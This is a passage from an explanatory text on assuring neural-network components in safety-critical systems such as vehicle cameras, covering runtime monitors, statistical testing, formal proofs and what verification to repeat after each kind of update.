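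They instead suggest running the network alongside a monitor. The monitor groups earlier inputs by similarity, using the network's internal values, and draws a box around each group. It accepts a new input that falls into a box where the network was right before, and rejects one that falls into a box where it was wrong. If the network is right on all of 300 new, independent inputs that fall into a box, its error rate there is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The inputs must be new because the team used the old ones to draw the box.

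Monitoring can handle inputs that nobody listed in advance, which a proof can't. But Bensalem and colleagues leave the combined guarantee for the whole monitored system to future work. They also point out that a monitor that rejects everything would be safe but useless, so a team has to measure how often the monitor interrupts normal operation.

The rest of the system can also compensate for some errors. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames, combined with software that follows the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. However, errors in successive frames are often related, as in the stopped-vehicle example.

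Proof is most useful for failures that are rare and confined to a narrow range. If a component fails only when the frost thickness is between 0.300 and 0.301, a test with 1,000 random values between 0 and 1 has a 37% chance of missing the failure. A verifier that returns a definite answer can't miss it. The result also doesn't depend on how often that thickness occurs, which matters when someone could cause the failure deliberately or when a hazard is too severe for a low average failure rate to make it acceptable.

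Most of the evidence for a camera therefore has to come from representative tests, monitoring and the design of the system, with proofs for the changes that matter most to the hazard. A proof can provide much more of the evidence for a component with a few well-defined numerical inputs, because the search space can cover most or all of the operating conditions. Both kinds of component still need tests of the released build.

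### After an update

Hawkins and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release. How much the team has to repeat depends on what it changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The network's weights, even slightly | All proofs and tests, and the comparison between the file and the build |
| The compiler, a library or the chip, with the same weights | The comparison with the verified file, the replay of counterexamples, and the timing and integration tests |
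| Compression of the weights | All proofs for the compressed network, and its accuracy and integration tests |
| The camera or image processing | New test photographs and their frost limits, then all proofs and tests |
| The operating conditions | Proofs for added scenes and transformations, and a new random sample; old proofs still hold for the old scenes |
| The braking software | The derivation of the component's requirement, and system tests; the proofs need repeating only if the requirement changes |
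| The requirement or the formula | The checks of the formula, and every query that the change affects |

A change of software library can require repeating the verification even for the first release. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the developers train a road-sign detector with TensorFlow, but the car's computer needs TensorFlow Lite, which stores the weights less precisely. They therefore rerun the verification on the car's hardware to check that the detector still meets its requirements. They would need to do the same if they switched libraries later.

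Sometimes a team needs new evidence even though the software hasn't changed. Paterson and colleagues report that clinical use of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A proof about the diagnosis alone would still hold, but the team would need a new requirement and new evidence for the marked area.

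The statistical evidence can be the most expensive part to renew. If a team releases four versions a year and uses the failures from each test to improve the next version, it needs a new random sample for each release. At 3,000 scenes per sample, that is 12,000 new scenes a year.
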